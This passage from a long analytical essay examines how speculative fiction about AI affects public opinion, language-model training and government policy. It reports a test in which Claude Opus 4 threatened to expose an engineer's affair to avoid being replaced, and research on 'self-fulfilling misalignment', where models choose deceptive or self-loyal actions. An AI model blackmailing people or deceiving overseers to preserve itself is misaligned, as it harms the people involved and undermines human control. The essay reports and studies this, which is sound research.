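| Willingness to use one | +0.16, not significant | +0.12, not significant |

The first result is large and lasting but not very surprising, because one question asked whether students could name chores a robot might do for an older person, and half of them had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do such chores. The second result is too imprecise to show whether the film changed students' willingness. Its standard error was 0.25, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.65.

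Appel and colleagues emphasize the film's indirect effect of 0.30 points on willingness to use a robot. Students who understood the robot better felt that it fitted their lives and principles better, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so the links from understanding to fit and from fit to willingness are correlational. The total effect was smaller than 0.30, so the film's other effects must have reduced willingness overall. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology can put people off it.

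In an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet. A short text is much closer to design fiction than a feature film is. The result suggests that a story can also distort judgment by making a product seem too safe, a risk that the charge of scaremongering doesn't cover.

### Whether people expect what they can picture

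The psychologist John Carroll's election experiment showed that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. If films about AI had the same effect, people who could easily picture a robot uprising would also tend to expect one. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) investigated this in *Envisioning AI futures* by interviewing 60 students in non-technical fields in Budapest, 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and 30 in 2024 and 2025. They first asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

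The students could picture disaster much more easily than success. Many mentioned *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, including some who had never seen the film they mentioned. The good futures they imagined were mostly vague or close to the present, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes.

Yet most of the students did not expect the disasters. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The most common view was that it exaggerates a real problem. Students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favorable to AI because they found the films so negative.

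These answers suggest that a vivid story does not automatically persuade people that its events are likely. However, they come from interviews with a small group of educated young people, not an experiment. The students also judged their own susceptibility, which people often do poorly. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up without being asked.

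Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real risk because it resembles a film. For design fiction, this may be a more serious danger than scaremongering.

### Attention to present harms

Another common objection is that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of this. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research program of Zurich's universities. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

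The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger means less about another. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because a headline has no characters or plot.

Institutions may behave differently from individuals. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

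In one version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. These are good objections, but they show only that the argument is unproven. To settle it, someone would have to trace what particular committees and funders did.

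AI risk campaigners have their own reason to avoid apocalyptic stories. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy or communications groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They report that concern rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damaged relationships. Their interest in finding messages that work gives them reason to test honestly, but also to report success. If they are right, an undramatic story about home visits may lead more people to act than a film about the end of the world.

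### From the cinema to a complaint form

Nearly all these studies tested films, headlines or labels. None tested a design fiction, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork.

A design fiction could have a larger effect on opinion. Most Americans had probably heard of killer robots before Young and Carpenter surveyed them, and a change of label is unlikely to alter an existing view. Nobody has a settled view about Morning Call, so the complaint form might be the first and only thing a person sees on the subject, as *Robot & Frank* may have been for some students.

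It could also have a smaller effect. A form takes two minutes to read and has no music or actors. In a workshop, a facilitator has usually told participants that the product is invented, and an engineer in the room can object to it. The audience is also tiny, so a story that misleads 12 engineers is a problem for their product but would hardly affect public opinion.

*Slaughterbots*, the film about palm-sized assassin drones, is a different case because it reached tens of millions of people. The experiments on the label don't rule out that it is scaremongering, since a viewer unmoved by two words might still be moved by a scene of students being massacred. But showing that the film frightened people wouldn't prove scaremongering either. Scaremongering means making people more afraid than the evidence justifies, and these experiments measured only opinions and fears, not whether they were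 justified. Critics would do better to challenge a film's assumptions, as Paul Scharre did.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, giving it information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) noted that the testers designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, blackmail or being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying the test was meant to provide "something to describe to policymakers" that was visceral enough to make the risk feel real.

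So the test was partly a speculative artifact, designed to have an emotional effect. The company and the affair were fictional, but the model really did produce the threats, so the test was not scaremongering. Anyone who repeats the result should also explain how few choices the model had. Otherwise, listeners will probably overestimate how often an ordinary AI office assistant would resort to blackmail.

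### When models learn from stories about AI

The blackmail test also drew attention to a newer concern, that stories about harmful AI might help cause the harms they describe. In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Later, in post-training, developers teach it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The pretraining text includes many stories about AI that deceives people or resists being switched off. Researchers call an AI "misaligned" when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. "Self-fulfilling misalignment" is the possibility that a model behaves this way because its training text describes AI behaving this way.

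Anthropic now thinks something like this happened. Euronews (2026) reports a company statement that traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers a more cautious technical account, suggesting that the model took the test for the beginning of a dramatic story. Its post-training had covered mostly ordinary conversations, so it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI behaves, "most likely" from science fiction.

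They offer some evidence for this from a related test about sabotaging research, in which the model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. That fits the idea that the model had learned how Claude should behave but still predicted that other AIs would misbehave. It doesn't show that those predictions came from fiction, since news reports and research papers also describe misbehaving AI.

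### Four models with different reading

In the most direct experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model on different text. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first version was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI behaving badly in one version's data and well in the other's.

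The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some of the scenarios came from *AI 2027*, the story in which an AI called Agent-4 deceives its makers. In one, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios but had not been written for the other set, which came from a textbook.

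| What the model read | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, textbook set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most AI content | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the results were much stronger for good examples than for bad ones. Extra documents about well-behaved AI produced a large improvement on both sets, while those about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices by six points on the first set and not at all on the second.

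The 45% is also less alarming than it sounds, because a model choosing at random between two answers would pick the misaligned one half the time. The model trained on ordinary text did slightly better than chance, and the one trained on extra bad examples did about as well as chance. These models may have learned little about how an AI should behave, rather than acquired a consistent tendency to misbehave. The filtered model's 31% is harder to explain this way and is better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models somewhat more misaligned.

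After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same safety post-training and prompted them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on extra stories about well-behaved AI. But the model pretrained on extra stories of bad behavior now did better than the ordinary-text model. The researchers suggest that learning what bad behavior looks like may make it easier to train away. Bad examples added only near the end of pretraining did cause a lasting increase in misaligned actions, so timing seems to matter.

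The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between runs. The models were far weaker than the best current ones, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than acting well over a long task. Training on text about good AI also did not protect the models when the researchers trained them further on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all four began to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

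OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* starts from the results of Tice and colleagues and treats the risk that today's AI agents learn from stories of losing control as worth testing.

### Filtering, or adding better stories

One remedy is to remove stories about dangerous AI from the training text. Tice and colleagues did this by filtering for a list of names and phrases. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, but this overstates the share of such stories because the filter was deliberately too broad. It caught technical terms such as "transformer" and any page that mentioned both a robot and a word like "dangerous", so it also removed a great deal of science and software writing. A model that had never read about AI deception might also be worse at recognizing it.

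Adding good examples worked better and required no filtering. It slightly reduced average scores on tests of general ability, by two to four percentage points. After post-training, filtering brought almost no further benefit to models that had been trained on good examples.

It is less clear whether the examples should be fiction. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added friendly AI characters to more than 5,000 public-domain stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories helped much less than the article-like documents. The researchers point out that many of the words in a novel describe scenery and plot, and that the article-like documents closely resembled the test questions.

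Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories described the characters' reasons and feelings. None involved blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to other training documents cut misbehavior on the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In one experiment, training on positive stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

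The two groups' results may differ because of the models, the stories or the tests. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its blackmail test reads like a story, so training on stories might prepare a model better for that test than for multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

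Their results also don't prove that bad fiction caused the original problem, since training on stories could correct behavior that had another cause. Stories also weren't the only training material that helped. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of practice scenarios 28 times larger. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs of one test, while every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has never blackmailed in that evaluation. That improvement came from several changes to training, so it can't be credited to stories alone.

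### Whether design fiction is common enough to matter

Fiction in general does influence language models. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) tested an older model, BERT, with and without fiction in its training text and found a significant effect, especially on the characters it produced. But design fiction is a tiny part of all fiction. Suppose that designers have put 10,000 pieces about AI online, with an average of 2,000 words each. At about four tokens for every three words, that is roughly 27 million tokens. As a share of a 500-billion-token training set, it comes to

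27 million ÷ 500 billion ≈ 0.005%

The number of pieces is a guess, but even ten times as many would make up only about 0.05%. Tice and colleagues had to add about 1%, all of it about misbehaving AI, to get their six-point increase, which did not carry over to the textbook questions. Design fiction is therefore very unlikely to noticeably affect a model through quantity alone.

However, Anthropic got a measurable improvement from only 14 million tokens of positive stories, about half as much text as in the example. It used them in a separate, concentrated stage of training, whereas a designer's stories would normally be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. The designer's stories could matter more if a developer happened to include them in a late stage of training.

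They could also matter if little else has been written on the same subject. The internet has much less text about AI systems more capable than people than about ordinary chatbots, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) repeats a warning that this smaller body of text appears far more negative. A model that came to represent itself as such a system might draw heavily on that text. A famous scenario like *AI 2027*, which people have copied, summarized and argued about, could make up a noticeable part of it, although nobody has measured how much.

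The content also matters. These researchers worry about text in which an AI has its own aims and lies to people or fights to survive. Morning Call records what Joan says without deceiving her or pursuing aims of its own, and the county's payment rule causes the harm. A model trained on the complaint form might learn that automated scores can be unfair, which would be a good thing.

Designers who write about scheming AI could borrow from the successful experiments and still keep the warning. In many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used, an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it, and Anthropic's stories explain the character's reasons. The "Light Mirror" step in the Black Mirror Writers Room already has students do something similar. In a second version of Morning Call, the agent could hear Joan say she is fine, remember that she said the same on the morning after a fall,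 and ask a nurse to visit. That version probably wouldn't measurably affect any model, but it would give the design team a feature to build.

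## Whether speculative work has changed government decisions

The designers of Morning Call could make the service request a nurse, but only the county could drop the rule that bases payment for home visits on a score. A speculative artifact can help with a harm like this only if it reaches officials and changes what they do. Designers and journalists have credited several works with changing what officials do. Process tracing can test whether a work caused such a change by checking each step between the two against documents and testimony.

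### What a claim of influence needs

Suppose a county commissioner sees Joan Pryce's complaint form in March, and the county stops paying by score in September. If the form caused the decision, four things must be true:

- The commissioner saw the form before the county decided.
- The form changed what the commissioner believed or asked.
- A decision followed that fits this change.
- Without the form, the county would have decided differently, or later.

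Designers can usually document that an official saw their work, because they were present. Showing that the decision would have been different without it is much harder, since nobody can observe the same county without the form. Researchers therefore have to look for other causes, such as a lawsuit or a budget cut. If a February draft had already dropped the payment rule before officials saw the form, that would almost refute the claim that the form caused the change.

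The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by how much it can prove. A true claim must pass a "hoop test", but a false one may pass it too. For example, the form must have come before the decision to have influenced it, but thousands of other things also came before the decision. "Smoking gun" evidence is hard to explain unless the claim is true. An email the commissioner sent the next morning, asking how many clients say they are fine when they are not, would come close.

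Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the form mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it did not)

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that the form mattered, which is odds of 1 to 4. The email has a 60% chance of existing if the form mattered and a 5% chance if it did not. The new odds are

1/4 × 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 3

or a 75% chance. Now suppose the only evidence is a statement by the form's designers that it was influential. They might well say so 90% of the time if it mattered and 70% of the time if it did not, which gives

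1/4 × 0.90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.32

or about 24%, hardly more than before. The percentages are invented, but most of the evidence in the cases below resembles the designers' statement more than the email.

### WarGames and the president's question

*WarGames* (1983) is a Hollywood thriller, not a design fiction, but it is a good benchmark because its influence on a government decision is unusually well documented. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war while thinking he is playing a game.

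President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* early through one of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, whose parents used to have the Reagans to dinner. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that he spotted Nancy Reagan's motorcade on a freeway shortly before the film's release, called her office the next day and arranged a screening. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, watched the film with the Reagans at Camp David on June 4, 1983.

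According to Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress the following Wednesday when he put down his notes and recounted the plot of *WarGames*. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on telecommunications and computer security that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role.

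Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan's question is about as strong as evidence of influence gets in this kind of history, because it is hard to see why he would have retold the plot of *WarGames* to a room of legislators if the film had not prompted the question.

The connection between the question and the directive is less certain. CIA files include a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) and a routing sheet dated September 7, 1983. According to the sheet, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, 82 days after Reagan's question. Its draft added computers, and the CIA official who filled in the sheet noted that this significantly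 changed the policy's scope.

Officials extended an old policy to computers, the subject of *WarGames*, which is roughly what one would expect if the film had influenced them. But the film does not appear in the draft or the routing sheet, and there were other reasons to add computers.

The NSA's own history, *American Cryptology Book IV*, attributes NSDD-145 to Soviet interception of American communications, security problems at the Moscow embassy, the exposure of the Walker spy ring and concern that somebody might penetrate American computers. It doesn't cite the film as a cause. The exposure of the Walker ring can't have been a cause, because Reagan signed the directive eight months before John Walker's arrest in May 1985. The other causes are plausible, but the mistake shows that official histories, too, can supply reasons after the fact.

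Experts had worried about computer security for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that people could break into networked machines. In 1972 testers attacked a Defense Intelligence Agency system and took control of it from a distant terminal, and in January 1981 the Defense Department set up a computer security center. Given that test and the center, Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, overstates when he says the department ignored Ware's warnings until Reagan raised the issue. Still, Reagan was apparently the first president to ask about the problem.

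Ware also helped to make the film. Lasker, who lived near RAND, and his co-writer doubted that NORAD's computer would accept calls from outside. Ware told them that officers left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. The film brought an expert's knowledge to a president who hadn't received it through official channels. This is a more modest achievement than discovering a harm, but it may be more useful.

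The United States would most likely have written some policy on computer security in the mid-1980s without *WarGames*. The film may have led to that policy sooner, and it may explain why a rewrite of telecommunications policy included computers. A note from deGraffenreid's group with its reasons for adding computers would resolve much more of this question than another interview about Camp David.

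Even if the film started the process, agencies then spent a year arguing about obscure administrative questions. CIA (1984) includes objections that the NSA would gain power over other agencies' budgets and equipment, and that the draft had strayed from its original purpose in its treatment of property leased by foreign governments. Congress later undid much of the result. The Computer Security Act of 1987 limited the NSA to technical assistance on civilian systems, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

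Recollections of the case also need checking. MEL Magazine reports that privacy concerns stopped the government from forming the committee that NSDD-145 called for, but according to the NSA's history, the committee existed and had its secretariat in NSA offices.

Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. In a 2018 Washington Times commentary, someone who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan describes *WarGames* as the only one known to have affected his thinking in office. The two statements are compatible, because a film can prompt a president to ask about computers without changing his opinion of nuclear war.

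Bankston recounts that congressional committees also watched clips of *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found NSDD-145 in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee on computer security. Any influence the subcommittee had on the directive is hard to separate from the film's, because the subcommittee had opened a hearing in September 1983 by playing a scene from it. The subcommittee then heard from Neal Patrick, a Milwaukee teenager whose group had broken into real computers, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Since the hearing covered both the film and an actual break-in, nobody can easily tell which one persuaded the members.

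### Fiction in the autonomous weapons talks

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have tried for more than a decade to have a similar influence on dozens of governments.

Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, studied the campaign by interviewing its leading advocates and observing its main events. These methods suit process tracing better than a survey does, because they can reveal who used a story and for what purpose. Carpenter cites a 2014 piece by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages," so at least one leading campaigner was willing to use a popular film to make its case.

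Carpenter builds on "constitutive" theories, in which fiction shapes what people take a thing to be instead of pushing them toward a particular decision. On this view, *RoboCop* gives a diplomat an idea of what a killer robot is, and the argument about a ban starts from that idea. This is believable, but advocates' explanations of why they chose a film are weak evidence for it, because only the diplomats could say how they interpreted the film.

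*Slaughterbots*, the film about palm-sized drones that recognize and kill their targets, reached governments more directly. Campaigners showed it in Geneva in November 2017, during expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An article in The Conversation says the film "put pressure on diplomats" at the talks, but it names no diplomat and describes no change of position. In December 2016, eleven months before the film's release, governments had already agreed to hold the talks, so the film could not have prompted them.

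Support for a treaty has grown since then. In November 2017, the campaign, Stop Killer Robots, counted 22 countries in favor of a ban. In November 2026, it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two counts don't measure the same thing, since a binding instrument could regulate some weapons without banning them. A large drone war in Ukraine and nine years of lobbying could also explain the growth. A researcher could look for an effect of the film by checking whether the delegations that attended the screening changed their statements sooner than those that did not.

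Governments have not made the decision that campaigners wanted. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states met in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most members want. The lack of a treaty therefore doesn't prove that *Slaughterbots* persuaded nobody, but any claim that it changed policy should identify a specific policy.

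### A wearable for dying and a whiff of 2030

ProtoPolicy, a 2015 British project, was much closer to design fiction as researchers practice it. Lancaster University and its partners, including the All-Party Parliamentary Design and Innovation Group, wanted to find out whether design fictions could help politicians and communities discuss a policy's possible effects. In *Design Fiction and Participation*, Darby (2023) looks back on this project and a later one that also worked with older people on government policy.

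The older people's ideas included an illuminated pool table and an umbrella with wifi. The team developed two concepts into full fictions. One, the Smart Object Therapist, is a professional who helps people get along with the smart devices in their homes. The other, Soulaje, is a wearable device for euthanasia, presented through a film, a user manual and a protest flyer. The flyer is a clever addition because it makes people who object to the product part of the fictional world, so they are harder for a politician to overlook.

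The House of Commons voted on Soulaje's subject in September 2015, rejecting a bill to legalize assisted dying by 330 votes to 118. Nothing suggests that Soulaje affected the vote either way. An all-party group also has no power to make policy, so showing it a fiction could influence a government decision only indirectly.

Darby claims two contributions for the thesis, a theoretical framework for participatory design fiction and a guide for people who run such projects. Darby doesn't claim that the thesis changed policy, so it would be unfair to judge it on that basis. Darby and colleagues later published a short guide to speculative design for policymakers in Malaysia in 2020. The method has therefore spread to another government's officials, but this doesn't show that it changed a decision in the first country.

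The best-known success story comes from Superflux, the London studio that made *Drone Aviary*, and does not involve AI. The government of the United Arab Emirates asked the studio to help officials think about the country's energy future. Anab Jain said in a 2017 TED talk that one participant could not imagine telling his son to give up driving. So the studio used chemicals to simulate what the air might be like in future years if nothing changed, and invited officials to breathe the samples. According to Jain, one whiff of the air of 2030 made the point better than any amount of data. The next day the government announced that it would invest billions of dollars in renewable energy.

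Jain added that the studio did not know what part its work had played. This is the most important sentence in the story, but people who repeat the story tend to leave it out.

The announcement fits the Emirates' Energy Strategy 2050, which the government launched in January 2017. The strategy called for 600 billion dirhams of investment, about $163 billion, and set a target mix of energy sources for 2050. Ministries could not have worked out such a mix overnight. Dubai had published its own clean energy strategy in November 2015, Abu Dhabi had founded the renewable energy company Masdar in 2006, and in 2016 both cities received bids for solar power at some of the lowest prices in the world. The national strategy also planned to get 12% of the country's energy from "clean coal," which would be an odd choice if the officials' reaction to dirty air had shaped the plan.

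A decision of this size was almost certainly complete before anyone opened a sample, so the timing that makes the story appealing is evidence against the idea that the samples prompted it. The samples may still have helped by reassuring officials about a plan they had already made, or by winning over a skeptic whose cooperation the plan needed. Finding out would require interviewing the officials and comparing drafts of the strategy from before and after the session.

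### The president and the Entity

A similar problem affects a well-known recent story about AI fiction and policy. On October 30, 2023, the day President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden, told the AP that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

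Reed was well placed to describe the screening and had worked on the order. But his remark was as much a joke as testimony, and it suggests that Biden was already worried. The same report lists other things that had alarmed Biden, including fake images of himself and software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

The dates make it unlikely that the film caused the order. It opened in American cinemas on July 12, 2023. On July 21, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May and met outside experts in June.

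The film could instead have changed the order's contents, and one passage does recall the Entity. The order asked companies to report on very powerful models, which it defined to include models that could evade human control through deception. But AI researchers had written about that danger for years, and some of them were advising governments in 2023. Most of the order dealt with subjects unrelated to the film, such as discrimination in housing, visas for skilled workers and the government's own use of AI.

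Reagan asked a general a question that the general then had to answer, and records on the rewritten policy begin later that summer. For Biden, the only evidence is an aide's remark about his mood. Showing that the film influenced the order would take something like a request from Biden to the drafting team, dated after the screening. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so any effect the film had on federal policy through it was brief.

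### Who read AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, the story in which an AI company loses control of its systems during a race with China, and that he worried about this sort of thing. He was speaking to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently talked on the same podcast to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story.

This is better evidence that an official encountered the work than most designers get, because it comes from the reader rather than the author. It doesn't show how the story affected Vance's views. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

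The fictional committee in *AI 2027* faces almost exactly this choice. The story may have made Vance think about the dilemma, but he might have given the same answer without reading it, because the argument about China was common in Washington long before April 2025. He had told a summit in Paris that February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If an earlier interviewer had asked him the same question about a pause, it would be useful to compare the two answers.

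The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that aimed mainly to speed up American AI by removing regulations and building data centers. It also recommended research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, which fits the concerns raised in *AI 2027*. Many companies and researchers had asked for the same research, so the recommendation isn't good evidence that the story influenced the plan.

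A story can also influence a reader in a direction its authors dislike. *AI 2027* shows an American company only months ahead of a Chinese rival, and an official who accepted that account of the race might conclude that the United States should go faster. A researcher who counted only cautious decisions as evidence of influence would miss this kind of influence.

### Governments that commission their own futures

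Some governments run foresight units, small teams that study possible futures and sometimes commission speculative artifacts about them instead of waiting for a film or podcast. When a government commissions a work, there is no need to prove that officials knew about it.

The British Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios about AI in 2030 for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. They vary in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, called "AI 'Wild West'," many different systems are available to anyone and criminals use them effectively. In another, AI falls short of expectations. Including that scenario was sensible because it lets a government test whether its plans would waste money if this happened.

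The government published the scenarios in the last week of October 2023, the same week that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The timing does not establish that the scenarios led to the institute, which grew out of a taskforce the government had announced in April with £100 million. The summit had also been planned since June. The scenarios may have affected what officials discussed there, and minutes and briefing papers could support that smaller claim.

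In 2019, France's Ministry of the Armed Forces tried something closer to design fiction when it announced the Red Team, a group of science fiction writers and illustrators who would imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. Military and scientific experts worked with them until the program ended in 2023. In one story, software filters what each community sees and hears, so neighbors no longer share a reality. When a biological attack hits a city, the army has to evacuate people whose filters hide the danger.

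In this scenario, the army's usual warnings would fail, so it would need either messengers whom each community trusts or a way to break through the filters. A commander could test both in an exercise. However, the ministry kept some of the Red Team's work secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a story changed an exercise or a purchase. Secrecy is reasonable for ideas about how to attack France, but it also protects the program from an evaluation that might find no effect.

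Neither government appears to have published a study comparing decisions made with and without the fictions. A ministry with ten planning teams could run one without much difficulty by giving the fictions to five teams, chosen at random, and asking an outsider to compare the plans. This would show officials whether the fictions change plans, though it might take years to learn whether they improve them.

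### Influence through agendas and vocabulary

Supporters of speculative work can reply that stories usually influence government decisions indirectly, by putting a subject on the agenda and giving people words for it. The effect spreads through journalists, advisers and voters until no single decision can be traced to it. If fiction works this way, process tracing will nearly always miss its influence.

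*WarGames* gives the reply some support. *Is this a game, or is it real?* quotes the historian Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organization asked officials whether the "WarGames Scenario" could happen. The Pentagon would therefore have had to answer the question even if Reagan had watched a different film at Camp David that Saturday, so the screening may have mattered much less than the film itself.

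David Kirby, who coined the term "diegetic prototype," told MEL Magazine about a "WarGames Effect," in which scientists advise on frightening films to win support for their cause. His examples include *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit the Earth. Their scientific advisers wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that made the danger hard to discuss, and Kirby says that public hearings followed. But NASA had already produced a survey plan for such objects in 1992 at Congress's request, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. Fiction about a subject often appears when interest in it is already growing, partly because writers follow the news.

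An agenda can also leave out a worse problem. *WarGames* made the outsider with a modem the popular image of computer crime, and Bankston thinks that image of the hacker still misleads people. While the film was in cinemas, John Walker was selling American code keys to the Soviet Union, as he had been since 1968. He had left the Navy by then and got the keys from accomplices with authorized access. If the film drew official attention toward teenagers and away from trusted employees, that influence would have been harmful.

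The reply becomes worthless if no evidence could count against it. If officials act, the fiction has influenced them, and if they do nothing, it is still influencing them diffusely. Someone who believes in diffuse influence should therefore say beforehand what it ought to look like. Several results would count against it:

- **The subject was already rising.** Hearings and parliamentary questions increase at the same rate before and after the work appears.
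- **The words don't travel.** Officials never use terms that come only from the work. "Intelligence explosion" would be no evidence for *AI 2027*, since the phrase dates from the 1960s, but "OpenBrain" in a committee's report would be.
- **Exposure makes no difference.** Countries where few people saw a film take up the subject as quickly as countries where it was a hit.
- **Only the makers and their allies repeat it.** Campaigners go on saying "slaughterbots" for years while delegations at the talks do not.

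Most of these checks would need only public records. A researcher could search government statements made in Geneva since 2014 for particular terms and arguments, comparing those from before and after the release of *Slaughterbots*. Failing to find the terms would seriously weaken the claim that the film supplied the vocabulary. Even if they did appear, that would not prove the film changed a vote, because diplomats can adopt a term while their instructions stay the same.

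For Morning Call, the equivalent would be councillors and journalists starting to talk about "polite clients," a problem they had no name for before. The county might still pay by the score. This diffuse influence is worth having, but a team that wants Joan to get her visits back needs the payment rule to change. The team should also record who saw the form and what they asked for next.

The table applies the same links to every case.

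| Case | Officials met the work | It changed what they believed or asked | A decision followed | The decision would otherwise have differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Yes | Yes, Reagan questioned Vessey about it | Yes, NSDD-145 | Plausible for its timing and scope, but not shown |
| *Slaughterbots* | Campaigners showed it during the talks | Not documented | No ban, and no mandate to negotiate one | No decision to assess |
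| ProtoPolicy | A parliamentary group was a partner | Not documented | None documented | No decision to assess |
| Emirates air samples | Yes, by the studio's account | Only by the studio's account | Yes, an energy strategy | Very unlikely |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Yes, by an aide's account | It added to existing worries, by the aide's account | Yes, an order already in preparation | Unlikely |
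| *AI 2027* | Yes, by Vance's own account | Not documented | None traced to it | No decision to assess |
| British AI scenarios | Yes, a government office prepared them | Not documented | An institute, which grew from an earlier taskforce | Not documented |
| French Red Team | Yes, the ministry commissioned it | Not public | Not public | Not public |

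## How the outputs could be evaluated

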